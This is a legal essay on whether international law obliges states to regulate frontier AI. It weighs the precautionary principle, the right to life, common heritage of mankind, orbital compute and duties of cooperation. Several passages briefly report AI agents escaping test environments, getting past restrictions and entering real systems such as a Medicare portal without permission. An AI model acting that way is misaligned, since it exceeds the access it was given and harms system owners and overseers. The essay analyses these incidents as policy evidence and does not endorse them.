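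### The argument, premise by premise

Druzin and colleagues begin by claiming that the risk of human extinction from AI is greater than zero. People might lose control of a system more intelligent than they are (the control problem), or a system might pursue a goal that its designers specified badly (the alignment problem). The worst case combines the two, because nobody could then correct the error. Druzin and colleagues do not claim that this is likely. They place AI among the risks where scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

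Their second premise is that precaution, which began in environmental protection, is now a general principle of international law that applies well beyond that field. The third is that the right to life obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them, whether the threat comes from a company, a disease or a landslide. They conclude that states must regulate AI development. A government would have to keep assessing the risk, maintain a legal framework for licensing and supervising development, and cooperate with other governments on precautions.

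The second premise extends the argument from known dangers to uncertain ones. Without it, the right to life would still require states to act against AI dangers that a reasonable government could foresee, but it might not require them to act against dangers that many experts consider imaginary.

### How strong is the evidence of danger?

Druzin and colleagues cite expert surveys from 2022, and better evidence now exists. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than a hundred experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varies widely. In the experts' judgment, the systems of early 2026 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. The report's evidence on biological weapons was more concrete. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to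 new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

The intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, which became public later in 2026, show that agents can get past restrictions and enter real systems without permission, a danger that was still largely theoretical in 2022. They do not show that extinction is likely.

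So the first premise is true but weak, because almost any powerful technology carries some risk of disaster. A legal duty requires a higher threshold of risk.

### Precaution in the courts

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted by states at a UN conference on environment and development in 1992. It calls on states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

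The principle rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but a government could still postpone a measure because it costs too much or because the possible damage is minor. The declaration is also not binding, and the principle refers only to the environment.

The most useful judicial treatment for AI is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). It sets out what a state owes when it sponsors a company that explores or mines the deep seabed. The seabed regulations had already made Principle 15 binding on sponsors. The Chamber held that precaution is also part of a sponsor's general obligation of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. A sponsor must act when the science is insufficient but there are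 "plausible indications of potential risks", and it breaches its obligation if it disregards those risks.

A plausible indication of risk is a sensible threshold for AI because it includes dangers that experts dispute but excludes purely invented ones. Test results suggesting that a model could help novices make a pathogen would surely meet it. Records of agents escaping their test environments probably would too, at least for harm to computer systems.

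But the Chamber was applying the law of the sea, under which a sponsoring state has agreed to supervise its contractors. It observed only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which suggests that it did not consider precaution a customary rule yet. In 2024 the full tribunal told states to apply precaution to greenhouse gas pollution of the oceans and said that scientific certainty was not required, but that opinion also concerned the marine environment.

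The International Court of Justice (2010) was more reserved in Pulp Mills. Argentina argued that Uruguay should have to prove its mills harmless. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty on the river, but refused to reverse the burden of proof. It did not settle whether precaution was part of general international law. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* complains that the Court preferred not to dwell on principles of environmental law, although both countries had invoked them.

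That ruling weakens one part of the case for AI regulation, the argument that precaution requires developers to prove their products safe before marketing them. Druzin and colleagues think this requirement is logical because developers hold most of the information, but they concede that this reading of precaution still lacks sufficient international support. After Pulp Mills, a state that sued another over a dangerous model should expect to bear the burden of proof. Legislatures may still put that burden on companies in a licensing law, as they commonly do for medicines, but the judgment does not support the claim that international law requires them to do so.

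A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel also left the status of precaution open in a dispute over genetically modified products, because it could decide the case without settling the question. The United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged European restrictions. The European side invoked precaution to justify bans by some of its member states, according to *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law. In its 2006 report, the panel acknowledged that several environmental agreements contained the principle, but it found no "authoritative decision" by an international court that recognised precaution as general or customary law, as the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale reports.

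Lawyers still disagree about the legal status of precaution and whether it applies outside environmental law. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated it as a guide to interpreting other rules, which falls short of an independent duty to regulate. On scope, Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and cite scholars who see a role for precaution outside environmental law. But they also cite Arie Trouwborst, who wrote in 2007 that general international law restricted the principle to the environment. The treaties show that states accept precaution in particular fields, but not yet in AI.

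Another dispute is whether precaution requires states to regulate or only permits them to. In a 2001 asbestos case, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A state that restricted frontier models could use this reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint, but the reasoning would not oblige a reluctant state to restrict them.

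Druzin and colleagues have good evidence that precaution is a principle of international environmental law, but they are too quick to infer that it is a general principle of all international law. It is safer to claim only that a state already under a duty of care may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring plausible dangers. That duty has to come from another rule, and the right to life is the best candidate they offer.

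### The duty to protect life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, prohibits the arbitrary deprivation of life. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors compliance with the treaty, interpreted the article in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. The committee's general comments do not bind states, but the International Court of Justice has said that it gives the committee's interpretations great weight.

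In the committee's reading, states must adopt laws or other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies. A state can be in breach even if nobody dies. The measures must be reasonable and not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. They include continuous supervision of private entities such as hospitals and transport companies. These duties do not depend on the technology involved, so the same reasoning should apply to a frontier developer whose product could foreseeably kill people.

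Other passages are more relevant to AI. The committee wants states to draw up contingency plans, where necessary, for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. It also requires them to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors. This duty supports safeguards on models that could help build such weapons. The committee thinks nobody should develop and operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. This condition is close to the reversed burden of proof that Druzin and colleagues want, but it applies only to weapons.

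The committee offers less support for precaution. It asks states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach" in a paragraph about the environment and climate change, but its general test is still whether a threat is reasonably foreseeable.

How imminent and specific a threat must be before a state must act depends on the kind of case. In *Osman* (1998), a teacher had become obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. Few AI dangers would meet that test. The Court applies a looser test to dangerous industrial activities. In *Öneryıldız* (2004), a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip had killed 39 people in the slum beside it. The Court required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such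 activities, without asking whether officials could have identified the victims in advance.

Frontier AI development is more like the rubbish tip case than the stalker case, because the danger comes from a continuing activity that the state can license. But the danger at the tip was better established than the danger from frontier AI. Methane was known to explode, and an expert report had warned the Turkish authorities about the site two years before the explosion.

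The Human Rights Committee considered a more distant threat in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which a group of Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas could make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. The islanders won on other rights, but they lost on the right to life because the majority thought Australia still had time to protect them. A government facing a complaint about AI could likewise argue that it still has time. That argument would be weaker if the complainants could show that nobody could stop the harm once it began.

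The right to life therefore supports regulating nearer dangers better than it supports regulating against extinction. A government that has seen a model help testers with a pathogen can foresee deaths. It is much harder to prove that a government should foresee extinction when the experts advising it disagree. Many safeguards, such as testing models and securing their weights, would reduce both kinds of danger, so a complainant has little reason to argue from extinction.

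### People in other countries

Suppose a model trained in California helps someone kill people in Kenya. Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", and the main human rights bodies disagree about whether the victims would be within US jurisdiction.

The UN Human Rights Committee would extend the covenant's protection to people abroad if the American activity affected their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". It also expects a state to regulate companies based in its territory whose activities have such effects abroad. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) points out that this arguably goes beyond the test other bodies commonly use, which is whether the state controls the person. The committee asks whether the state controls the person's enjoyment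 of the right. The United States has long held the much narrower view that the covenant protects only people who are both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment that people abroad come within the jurisdiction of the state where a harmful activity takes place if that state effectively controls the activity and the activity has a causal link to the violation of their rights. A government that can license or close an AI developer would seem to have that control. The causal link would be harder to prove if a criminal misused the developer's model.

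The European Court of Human Rights rejected this approach in April 2024, when it decided two climate cases on the same day. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, brought by an association of older Swiss women, the Court held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life because its climate legislation had serious gaps, including the lack of a carbon budget. It did not rule separately on the right to life. In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young people in Portugal sued Portugal and 32 other states. The Court held that they were outside the jurisdiction of the other 32, even though those states could control the emissions that affected them. It feared that ruling otherwise would make states responsible to people almost anywhere in the world. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

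Under the European approach, the victims in Kenya could not bring a case against Britain over a model trained in London, but people in Britain could. This restriction matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. If a model could kill everyone, the people of its home state are in danger too, and protecting them would require the same supervision of the developer as protecting Kenyans. The European approach leaves a large gap when the danger falls mainly on foreigners.

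*KlimaSeniorinnen* would be an imperfect precedent even for people in Britain. The European Court of Human Rights could rely on a broad scientific consensus about climate change and on targets that states had accepted. There is no comparable consensus about losing control of AI, and no agreed limit against which to judge a government's conduct.

### Objections to a duty to regulate

Critics argue that precaution would give up real benefits because of speculative fears. Druzin and colleagues discuss the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wants regulators to wait until they know more, and the policy analysts Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, who warn of lost growth and social progress. The right to life can also support this objection. If AI speeds up the search for a cure, delaying AI will lead to more deaths, which are also irreversible.

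Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio principle refers to cost-effectiveness, which means choosing the least costly way to reach a given level of safety. It does not require states to weigh every benefit of AI against every risk. They add that Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of precaution, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

This is a good reply to the claim that states should do nothing, but it does not show how much they should do. Testing a dangerous model before release may delay its benefits by weeks, whereas a long halt to training could delay them by years. Whether a long halt is worth the delay depends heavily on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. The objection is therefore much stronger against a general limit on training than against assessment and supervision.

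A duty to regulate also does not determine which rule a government must adopt. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later research. Human rights courts let governments choose the means, but the courts intervene when safeguards are missing or plainly inadequate. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned a gold mine that used cyanide, the European Court faulted the government for failing to assess the risks seriously and inform the public. A court could use similar reasoning against a government that had never assessed its frontier developers, but it would have much more difficulty deciding how many FLOP should trigger a licence.

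Expert disagreement is the most serious of these objections. Precaution exists to deal with scientific doubt, and Druzin and colleagues recall that small island states used it in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador said in 1991. The islanders were right about the danger, but international courts began to spell out states' climate duties only decades later, when the science was far more settled. If AI followed the same course, a binding judgment could come too late to help.

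The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove ineffective or harmful, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. The best legal response is probably a duty to investigate, since a government that refuses to test models cannot convincingly cite the lack of test results as a reason not to regulate. Assessment is also much less burdensome than a ban, and it can reduce the disagreement that makes stronger duties hard to justify.

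### Which safety duties follow, and who could hear a claim?

Of the possible safety duties, the right to life best supports a state duty to assess and supervise developers. It also supports a duty to secure model weights where theft would foreseeably put lives at risk, since the European Court requires states to regulate the security of dangerous activities. It could require a state to stop a particular training run if no lesser measure would protect people. It does not support a general cap on training while the danger is so disputed, partly because the Human Rights Committee does not ask states to accept disproportionate burdens.

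The right to life gives weaker support to duties between governments. The committee asks states to consult and notify one another about environmental dangers, but has not extended this to AI. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant. That order concerned two neighbours and the sea between them, so it is only an analogy for sharing a model's test results.

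Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it already has courts and monitoring bodies that can hear complaints. The table shows what the main courts and bodies could do about frontier AI.

| Body | What it could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Committee | Question governments during regular reviews, and hear individual complaints against states that accept this procedure | The United States and Britain do not accept individual complaints, and China has not ratified the covenant |
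| European Court of Human Rights | Give binding judgments against its 46 member states, including Britain and France | It rarely protects people outside a state's territory |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Apply its test of control over the source of harm | The United States has not accepted its jurisdiction |
| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | Hear petitions against the United States under a 1948 declaration of rights | It can only make recommendations, and Washington regards the declaration as non-binding |
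| International Court of Justice | Give an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly asks for one | The opinion would not bind states |

A binding judgment against the United States or China is therefore unlikely on this basis. American courts offer little help either, because the United States ratified the covenant on the understanding that its main provisions would not be directly enforceable there. Britain is more exposed to a claim because it is home to important frontier developers, and people on its territory can take it to the European Court. They would first have to go through the British courts, and would also have to show that the danger affected them seriously enough to bring a case. The individual women in *KlimaSeniorinnen* failed that test, though their association's claim succeeded.

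## Could frontier AI be the common heritage of mankind?

Under the duty of prevention and the right to life, frontier AI still belongs to whoever builds it, and the home state must supervise. The common heritage of mankind is a far more radical legal status. Nobody may own a resource with this status, an international body manages the resource, and all countries share the benefits. The deep seabed is the main example. Several writers would extend the status to AI. States could do so by treaty, but existing law does not. The status would be hard to apply to chips, which are on national territory, and to model weights, which anyone with access can copy.

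### Malta's proposal

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, spent most of a morning telling delegates about the ocean floor. Much of it lay beyond any state's jurisdiction, and parts of it were covered with manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo quoted estimates that, at the 1960 rate of consumption, the nodules in the Pacific alone held enough copper for 6,000 years, compared with 40 years' worth on land. Companies are still preparing to mine the nodules nearly sixty years later.

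In the UN General Assembly's official record, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo argues that international law encouraged countries with the right technology to take the seabed for themselves. He feared that some might use it to achieve "near-unbreakable world dominance", and that the scramble for it would surpass the colonial one in Africa and Asia. People now have similar fears about a few AI companies and their governments, which probably explains much of the analogy's appeal.

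The phrase "common heritage" was already in use. Pardo himself quoted a resolution, passed that July by a conference of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges, that called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind". He contributed a programme for governments, which Elisabeth Mann Borgese summarises in her introduction to his collected speeches, *The Common Heritage* (Pardo, 1975). The programme called for the General Assembly to declare the seabed a common heritage, agree on principles, and then negotiate a treaty to create a new kind of international organisation to manage the seabed's wealth.

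The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (Resolution 2749, 1970) took the first two steps. The Assembly adopted it by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea then made the declaration's main principles binding treaty law.

### How the seabed regime works

Lawyers usually divide common heritage into about five elements, though their lists differ. The table shows what each means for the "Area", the convention's name for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

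| Element | What it means on the deep seabed |
|---|---|
| No appropriation | No state, company or person may claim any part of the Area. A miner can own minerals only after recovering them under the rules |
| International management | A company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a member state |
| Shared benefits | The Authority must provide for the equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits, with special regard to developing countries |
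| Peaceful use | States may use the Area only for peaceful purposes |
| Care for later generations | The Authority must protect the marine environment and manage the minerals rationally |

Care for later generations is the least explicit of these elements. The 1970 declaration never mentions future generations, and lawyers infer the element from the word "heritage" and from the rules on conservation.

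The convention vests all rights to the minerals in mankind as a whole, and Article 137, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, requires the Authority to act on mankind's behalf. In the basic scheme, a company that wants to explore must propose an area big enough for two mines. The Authority gives the company one half and reserves the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is supposed to run.

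The Authority has granted about thirty exploration contracts, but its members were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining when Galindo published his history of the idea, *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage* (2026). Contractors have trained scientists from developing countries and supplied data, but there has been no mining revenue to share, so the main benefit Pardo promised remains untested.

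The seabed regime's safety rules have had more effect. The 1970 declaration makes each state responsible for ensuring that private companies under its jurisdiction follow the rules, and the convention repeats this. The seabed tribunal's 2011 opinion on sponsoring states interprets that obligation and sets a precautionary standard of due diligence. The Authority's governing council may also issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

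If states copied these arrangements for AI, a developer would need a contract from an international body as well as its own government's approval, and that body could halt a dangerous training run. Neither the duty of prevention nor human rights law gives an international body that power. Common heritage could therefore support even the strictest safety duties, if states agreed to apply it.

### The retreat of 1994

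The convention's original 1982 text required mining companies to make their technology available to the Enterprise, on fair commercial terms, if the Enterprise could not get suitable equipment on the open market. The United States and several other industrialised countries rejected this and other parts of the scheme, and most of them stayed out of the convention for years.

Negotiators solved the problem by rewriting Part XI without formally amending it. The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) provides that the two texts form a single instrument and that the newer one prevails if they conflict. Its annex sets aside the original article on technology transfer. Instead, states are to promote scientific cooperation and training, and the Enterprise and developing countries must seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. Seabed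 mining must also follow "sound commercial principles".

States kept another safeguard, Article 302 of the 1982 convention. *Technology Transfer*, an entry on UNCLOS Debate, a website about the American debate over ratification, points out that the article lets a state withhold information if disclosing it would be contrary to its essential security interests.

The precedent suggests that common heritage status is unlikely to give every country a copy of a frontier model. Governments refused to make companies hand over machines for collecting seabed nodules. They would be far less willing to make companies hand over model weights, which may be worth more and have military uses.

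But the agreement kept benefit-sharing. The Authority still controls access to the minerals, reserves areas for developing countries and must share whatever revenue it receives. Industrialised countries negotiated lighter obligations, and most of them then joined.

### The American licences

The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it or the convention. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 American statute. Five days later, the American subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for a permit to mine part of the Pacific beyond national jurisdiction. In January 2026 the US ocean agency shortened the procedure by letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

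The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that a treaty cannot bind a country that never joined it. The statute also disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state may unilaterally authorise mining in the Area, and China also condemned the plan.

If common heritage is only a treaty rule, the United States is free to license its companies, but if it has become customary law, the United States needs another defence, such as having objected persistently while the custom formed. Its record of objecting is mixed. In the 1980 statute, Congress noted that the United States had voted for the 1970 declaration, but with the expectation that a later treaty would define the principle.

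*Unlocking the global commons* (Rometius and Wang, 2025) found the same split among governments negotiating the Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ) Agreement, a new treaty on marine life in international waters. Developing countries called common heritage customary law, while developed countries traced it to treaties. Rometius and Wang conclude that it works more as a philosophical ideal than as "instant custom". That seems too dismissive for the deep seabed, where about 170 parties accept detailed rules, but it is a fair warning against assuming that the principle binds everyone in a new field.

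The dispute matters for AI mainly because the United States is outside the treaty. The seabed regime can function without it, since companies from other countries still need the Authority's contracts, but an AI regime without it would not cover many of the leading developers.

### Why some writers want to extend it

The most ambitious proposal comes from Tzimas, in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle* (2018). He expects AI to pass through three legal stages. At first, it is property. In the second stage, he would treat AI and whatever it creates as a global commons under common heritage rules. Eventually, AI may become so autonomous that the law should treat it as a person.

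Tzimas gives two main reasons for treating AI as common heritage. If a highly autonomous system invents something that its programming did not determine, he considers it unfair to give the patent to the company that owns the system. He also thinks it dangerous to leave a technology with such large consequences to private profit or to the "egoistic interests" of states. The argument about patents is narrow, since legislators could change patent law without changing who owns the models. The argument about danger is more relevant, but it supports public control in general, which states can exercise by regulating private property without making it common heritage.

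In *Artificial Intelligence as A Common Heritage of Mankind*, Wye and Su (2023) propose freeing basic components of AI from intellectual property rights so that more people could experiment and build useful applications. *Human Rights In The Age Of Algorithms*, published by the legal news site LiveLaw, also connects the shared-heritage idea to fairer access. These arguments are about distribution and can work against safety. Opening up the components of a recommendation system may do little harm, but if the weights of a model that can help people make weapons were published, no one could control who used the model.

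The proposals to treat AI as common heritage have different goals. Their supporters may want fewer people to have dangerous models or more people to have useful ones, and the seabed rules would not settle which goal comes first.

### Development

Common heritage attaches to a place and its resources, whereas frontier AI development is an activity. The convention regulates activities only because they happen in the Area, the international seabed. A mining company can develop its machines at home under national law, and needs the Authority's permission only when it takes them to the Area. Most AI laboratories do all their development within national territory.

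The requirement of peaceful use would also rule out military models, which neither the United States nor China is likely to give up. Tzimas's list of elements includes open access to research, and the 1970 declaration likewise calls for the "effective publication" of research programmes and the spread of their results. Publication carries little risk in oceanography. In AI, it would suit safety tests and methods of protection, but a duty to publish without exceptions could spread instructions for building a dangerous model.

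Of the elements of common heritage, international management would help most. It could include the licensing and emergency powers that the Seabed Authority already has. But a treaty could create these powers without banning appropriation, since treaties can subject privately owned activities to international inspection.

### Compute

Compute resembles seabed minerals in that one user's share reduces what is left for others, since two laboratories cannot use the same chip at the same time. It would therefore make sense to speak of sharing compute, for example by reserving machine time for researchers in poorer countries.

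The other features weigh against treating frontier AI as common heritage. Data centres stand on national territory and usually have private owners. The seabed was comparatively easy to declare a common heritage because no state had to surrender territory it considered its own and no company had to give up a working mine. Applying the ban on appropriation to existing data centres would amount to expropriating them. Governments would have to change their property laws and, in many countries, pay compensation, which would be enormous for the largest data centres.

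States once applied a heritage label to resources inside their borders, then abandoned it. In 1983 members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a non-binding text stating that plant genetic resources were a "heritage of mankind" and should therefore be available without restriction. Developing countries later objected that foreign companies could take their seeds freely and sell back patented varieties. In 1992 the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised that each state has sovereign rights over its own genetic resources. Having taken back control of seeds, governments seem unlikely to give up control of data centres.

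### Weights

When one company takes a seabed nodule, nobody else can have it. Copying a model's weights, however, leaves the original as it was, and a second developer can train a similar model without using up the first. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) says that AI includes intangible goods that people can replicate and deploy "virtually anywhere". UNCTAD, the UN body for trade and development, describes AI as a public good, an economic and political idea that does not prohibit ownership. Since nobody can exhaust a model, the usual argument against letting the first comers take everything is much weaker for AI.

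Pardo's fear of dominance still applies. A company can keep its weights secret and stop others from using them, even though sharing them would not deplete them. The case for treating weights as common heritage would therefore have to rest on the danger of concentrated power, and its proponents would have to explain why competition law or a duty to provide access could not address that danger.

The best precedent for applying common heritage to something that can be copied is the BBNJ Agreement. Galindo reports that it entered into force on 17 January 2026 and names the common heritage of humankind among its principles. Its benefit-sharing rules cover digital sequence information, meaning the genetic code of marine organisms stored as data. Negotiators included the data because companies could otherwise have avoided sharing benefits by working from the file instead of the organism.

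This shows that international benefit-sharing duties can cover information, but not that they cover all valuable information, because the duty here begins with an organism collected beyond national jurisdiction. A model trained in Texas on web text has no comparable origin.

Rometius and Wang also identify two practical problems with the biodiversity treaty that would probably recur with AI. Heavy early payments could discourage research that may never make money, so they suggest phasing in the obligations as a product approaches the market. They also doubt that giving countries advanced technology achieves much if they lack the means to use it. A government that received a copy of a frontier model might lack the data centres to run it at a useful scale, and would become another target for thieves. Giving the government access through the developer's servers, or a share of revenue, would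 be safer.

### Humanity's data

The best reply to these objections starts from the fact that a large language model gets its abilities from books, websites, conversations and computer code that very large numbers of people wrote over centuries. On this view, a company that trains such a model has enclosed something that humanity made, much as a mining company might fence off the ocean floor.

This is a reasonable moral argument for sharing some of the proceeds, but it does not establish that frontier AI is legally common heritage. Many of the works used in training have identifiable authors, whose copyright gives them individual claims against the developer. Works in the public domain remain available to everyone after training, so the developer has not closed them off. Dictionaries and encyclopaedias also depend on a shared inheritance, but states do not treat them as common heritage.

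The argument also supports duties to share benefits much better than it supports safety duties, because a rule designed to prevent disasters should not depend on where a model's training data came from. If humanity's contribution to that data makes a model common heritage, a harmless translation model would qualify as easily as a dangerous one, and a dangerous model trained mainly on machine-generated data might not qualify.

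### A status made by treaty

States make international law and can give common heritage status to whatever they choose. No rule reserves it for natural things or for places without a sovereign. Pardo was already thinking beyond the seabed by 1969, when he told the General Assembly that disarmament was closely connected with "the control of technology for human benefit".

Two texts show how states have handled heritage that is man-made, on national soil or purely informational. The 1972 World Heritage Convention covers cathedrals and old cities. Its parties recognise a common duty to cooperate in protecting such places, but they expressly preserve national sovereignty and property rights. In 1997 UNESCO adopted a non-binding declaration that calls the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", a deliberate qualification. In both cases states used the word "heritage" but avoided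 the ban on ownership and the international management that distinguish the seabed regime.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 also applies the common heritage principle in full, making the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and committing its parties to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible. It has fewer than twenty parties, and the United States, China and Russia have not joined. Countries that expected to reach the Moon had little reason to promise a share of its resources in advance.

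A treaty could avoid some of these difficulties by applying only to future models that states build together. In a joint international laboratory, no company would lose property and no state would give up exclusive control over an existing model. The founding states could declare the resulting weights a common heritage and agree from the start who may use them. This approach would be workable, but it would leave every private laboratory under ordinary national law.

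### Compute in orbit

Orbit is the only place beyond national territory where companies have begun to put AI chips. In May 2025 a Chinese project launched the first 12 of 2,800 satellites planned for a computing network. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an advanced Nvidia chip, and it later reported training a small language model on the chip. The same month, Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres.

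These are mostly plans. A single chip is far fewer than the tens of thousands or more that a frontier training run needs, and the companies still have to show that they can cool, repair and connect so many machines in space at a tolerable cost. If they succeed, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 will apply directly to the hardware. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the treaty.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty provides that states shall explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and calls this use "the province of all mankind". Despite the similar wording, its legal effect is much weaker than that of common heritage. The same article leaves every state free to use space. Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of it, but the treaty creates no authority to manage orbits. It also sets no rule for dividing profits, and operators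 of communications satellites have kept their revenue for decades. In 1996 the General Assembly declared that states may freely decide the terms on which they cooperate in space, which makes it harder to read Article I as requiring them to share the benefits.

No state can claim sovereignty over an orbit, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite retains jurisdiction over it, and being in space does not change who owns it. A company therefore cannot escape regulation by moving its computers into orbit, and other countries gain no share in them.

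Article VI is the most useful provision for AI safety because it requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities in space by the appropriate state. A state that licensed a launch and then neglected supervision for years would not meet this standard. No general treaty explicitly imposes this duty for data centres on the ground, so governments have to infer one from the duty of prevention. The supervision should include keeping the satellites safe, and there is a good argument that it also covers what their computers do, because the computation takes place in space. A government could reply that the negotiators had spacecraft in mind and that a training run directed from California is an activity on Earth. States have not yet had to choose between these readings.

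Article VI also makes states internationally responsible for private activities in space, which many space lawyers take to mean that a company's conduct counts as the state's own. If OpenAI's agent had been running on an American satellite when it entered the Medicare portal, Australia could have argued that the breach was a national activity for which the United States was directly responsible, and not only for poor supervision. Australia would still have had to show that the agent violated a rule of international law and that the intrusion was an activity in space.

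Other parts of space law offer less. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even without fault. But negotiators were thinking of falling debris and defined damage as injury, illness, death or loss of property, so a cyberattack by a model on board would be hard to fit within the definition. When a state registers a satellite with the UN, it must report the object's "general function", but it might write only "data processing" and not mention the model. The Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit one another's installations on the Moon, but not satellites in orbit. The Moon Agreement covers orbits around the Moon but not those around the Earth.

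States therefore have a duty to supervise orbital compute, but the obligations of common heritage do not apply to it. This helps anyone who wants safety duties that the main AI powers have already accepted, although it would not protect people from models trained on the ground.

### Why the elements come together

A government that called frontier AI a common heritage to make another government restrain its laboratories would have to accept the same principle for its own laboratories. If the United States argued on this basis that China must secure its model weights, China could answer that American weights belong to mankind too, and that an international body should license American laboratories and share out their revenue.

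The elements also depend on one another. If ownership were banned but benefits were not shared, states would give up a valuable resource for nothing. Without international management, the country holding the resource would decide how much of the benefits to share. The 1970 declaration therefore combined all these elements, and the convention's parties have agreed not to amend its basic principle of common heritage. The 1994 agreement reduced what companies had to give, but it did not let them mine without the Authority or keep everything they earned.

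States can create safety duties without declaring frontier AI the common heritage of mankind. They can promise to inspect laboratories, protect model weights and report accidents while leaving ownership as it is. Climate negotiators took a similar course when they called climate change a common "concern" instead of a common heritage. If a government that wants only safety invokes common heritage, it gives other countries a principled claim to a share of its AI industry and a say in how that industry operates.

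## Does a danger shared by all states oblige them to cooperate?

Calling a problem a common concern of humankind gives all states a legitimate interest in it, but its sources stay under national sovereignty. States also have a general duty to cooperate, which requires them to notify and consult one another, exchange information and negotiate in good faith, but not to reach agreement. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that this duty is customary law where the environment is in danger. Its application to frontier AI is less certain. Recognising the gravest AI dangers as a common concern would strengthen the case for cooperation, but would not by itself limit training runs.

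### A pledge in the UN Charter

The duty's oldest general basis is the UN Charter of 1945. Under Article 1(3), one of the UN's purposes is to achieve international cooperation in solving economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. Article 55 adds health problems, and in Article 56 the members pledge to take joint and separate action, in cooperation with the UN, to solve them. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would be such a problem, whether or not an AI model helped design it. But the pledge is too general to imply a deadline for reporting an accident.

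The General Assembly elaborated the duty in the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, which it adopted by consensus. Under the declaration, states must cooperate whatever their political and economic systems. They "shall" cooperate to maintain international peace and security, but only "should" do so in science and technology. A government relying on the declaration for AI would therefore have a stronger case if it presented the danger as a threat to peace rather than as a matter of technology policy.

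### The plant at Sellafield

In 2001 Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening the MOX Plant, which would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. Ireland feared radioactive pollution, while Britain argued that any risk was infinitesimal. Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to keep the plant closed until an arbitral tribunal could meet to decide the case.

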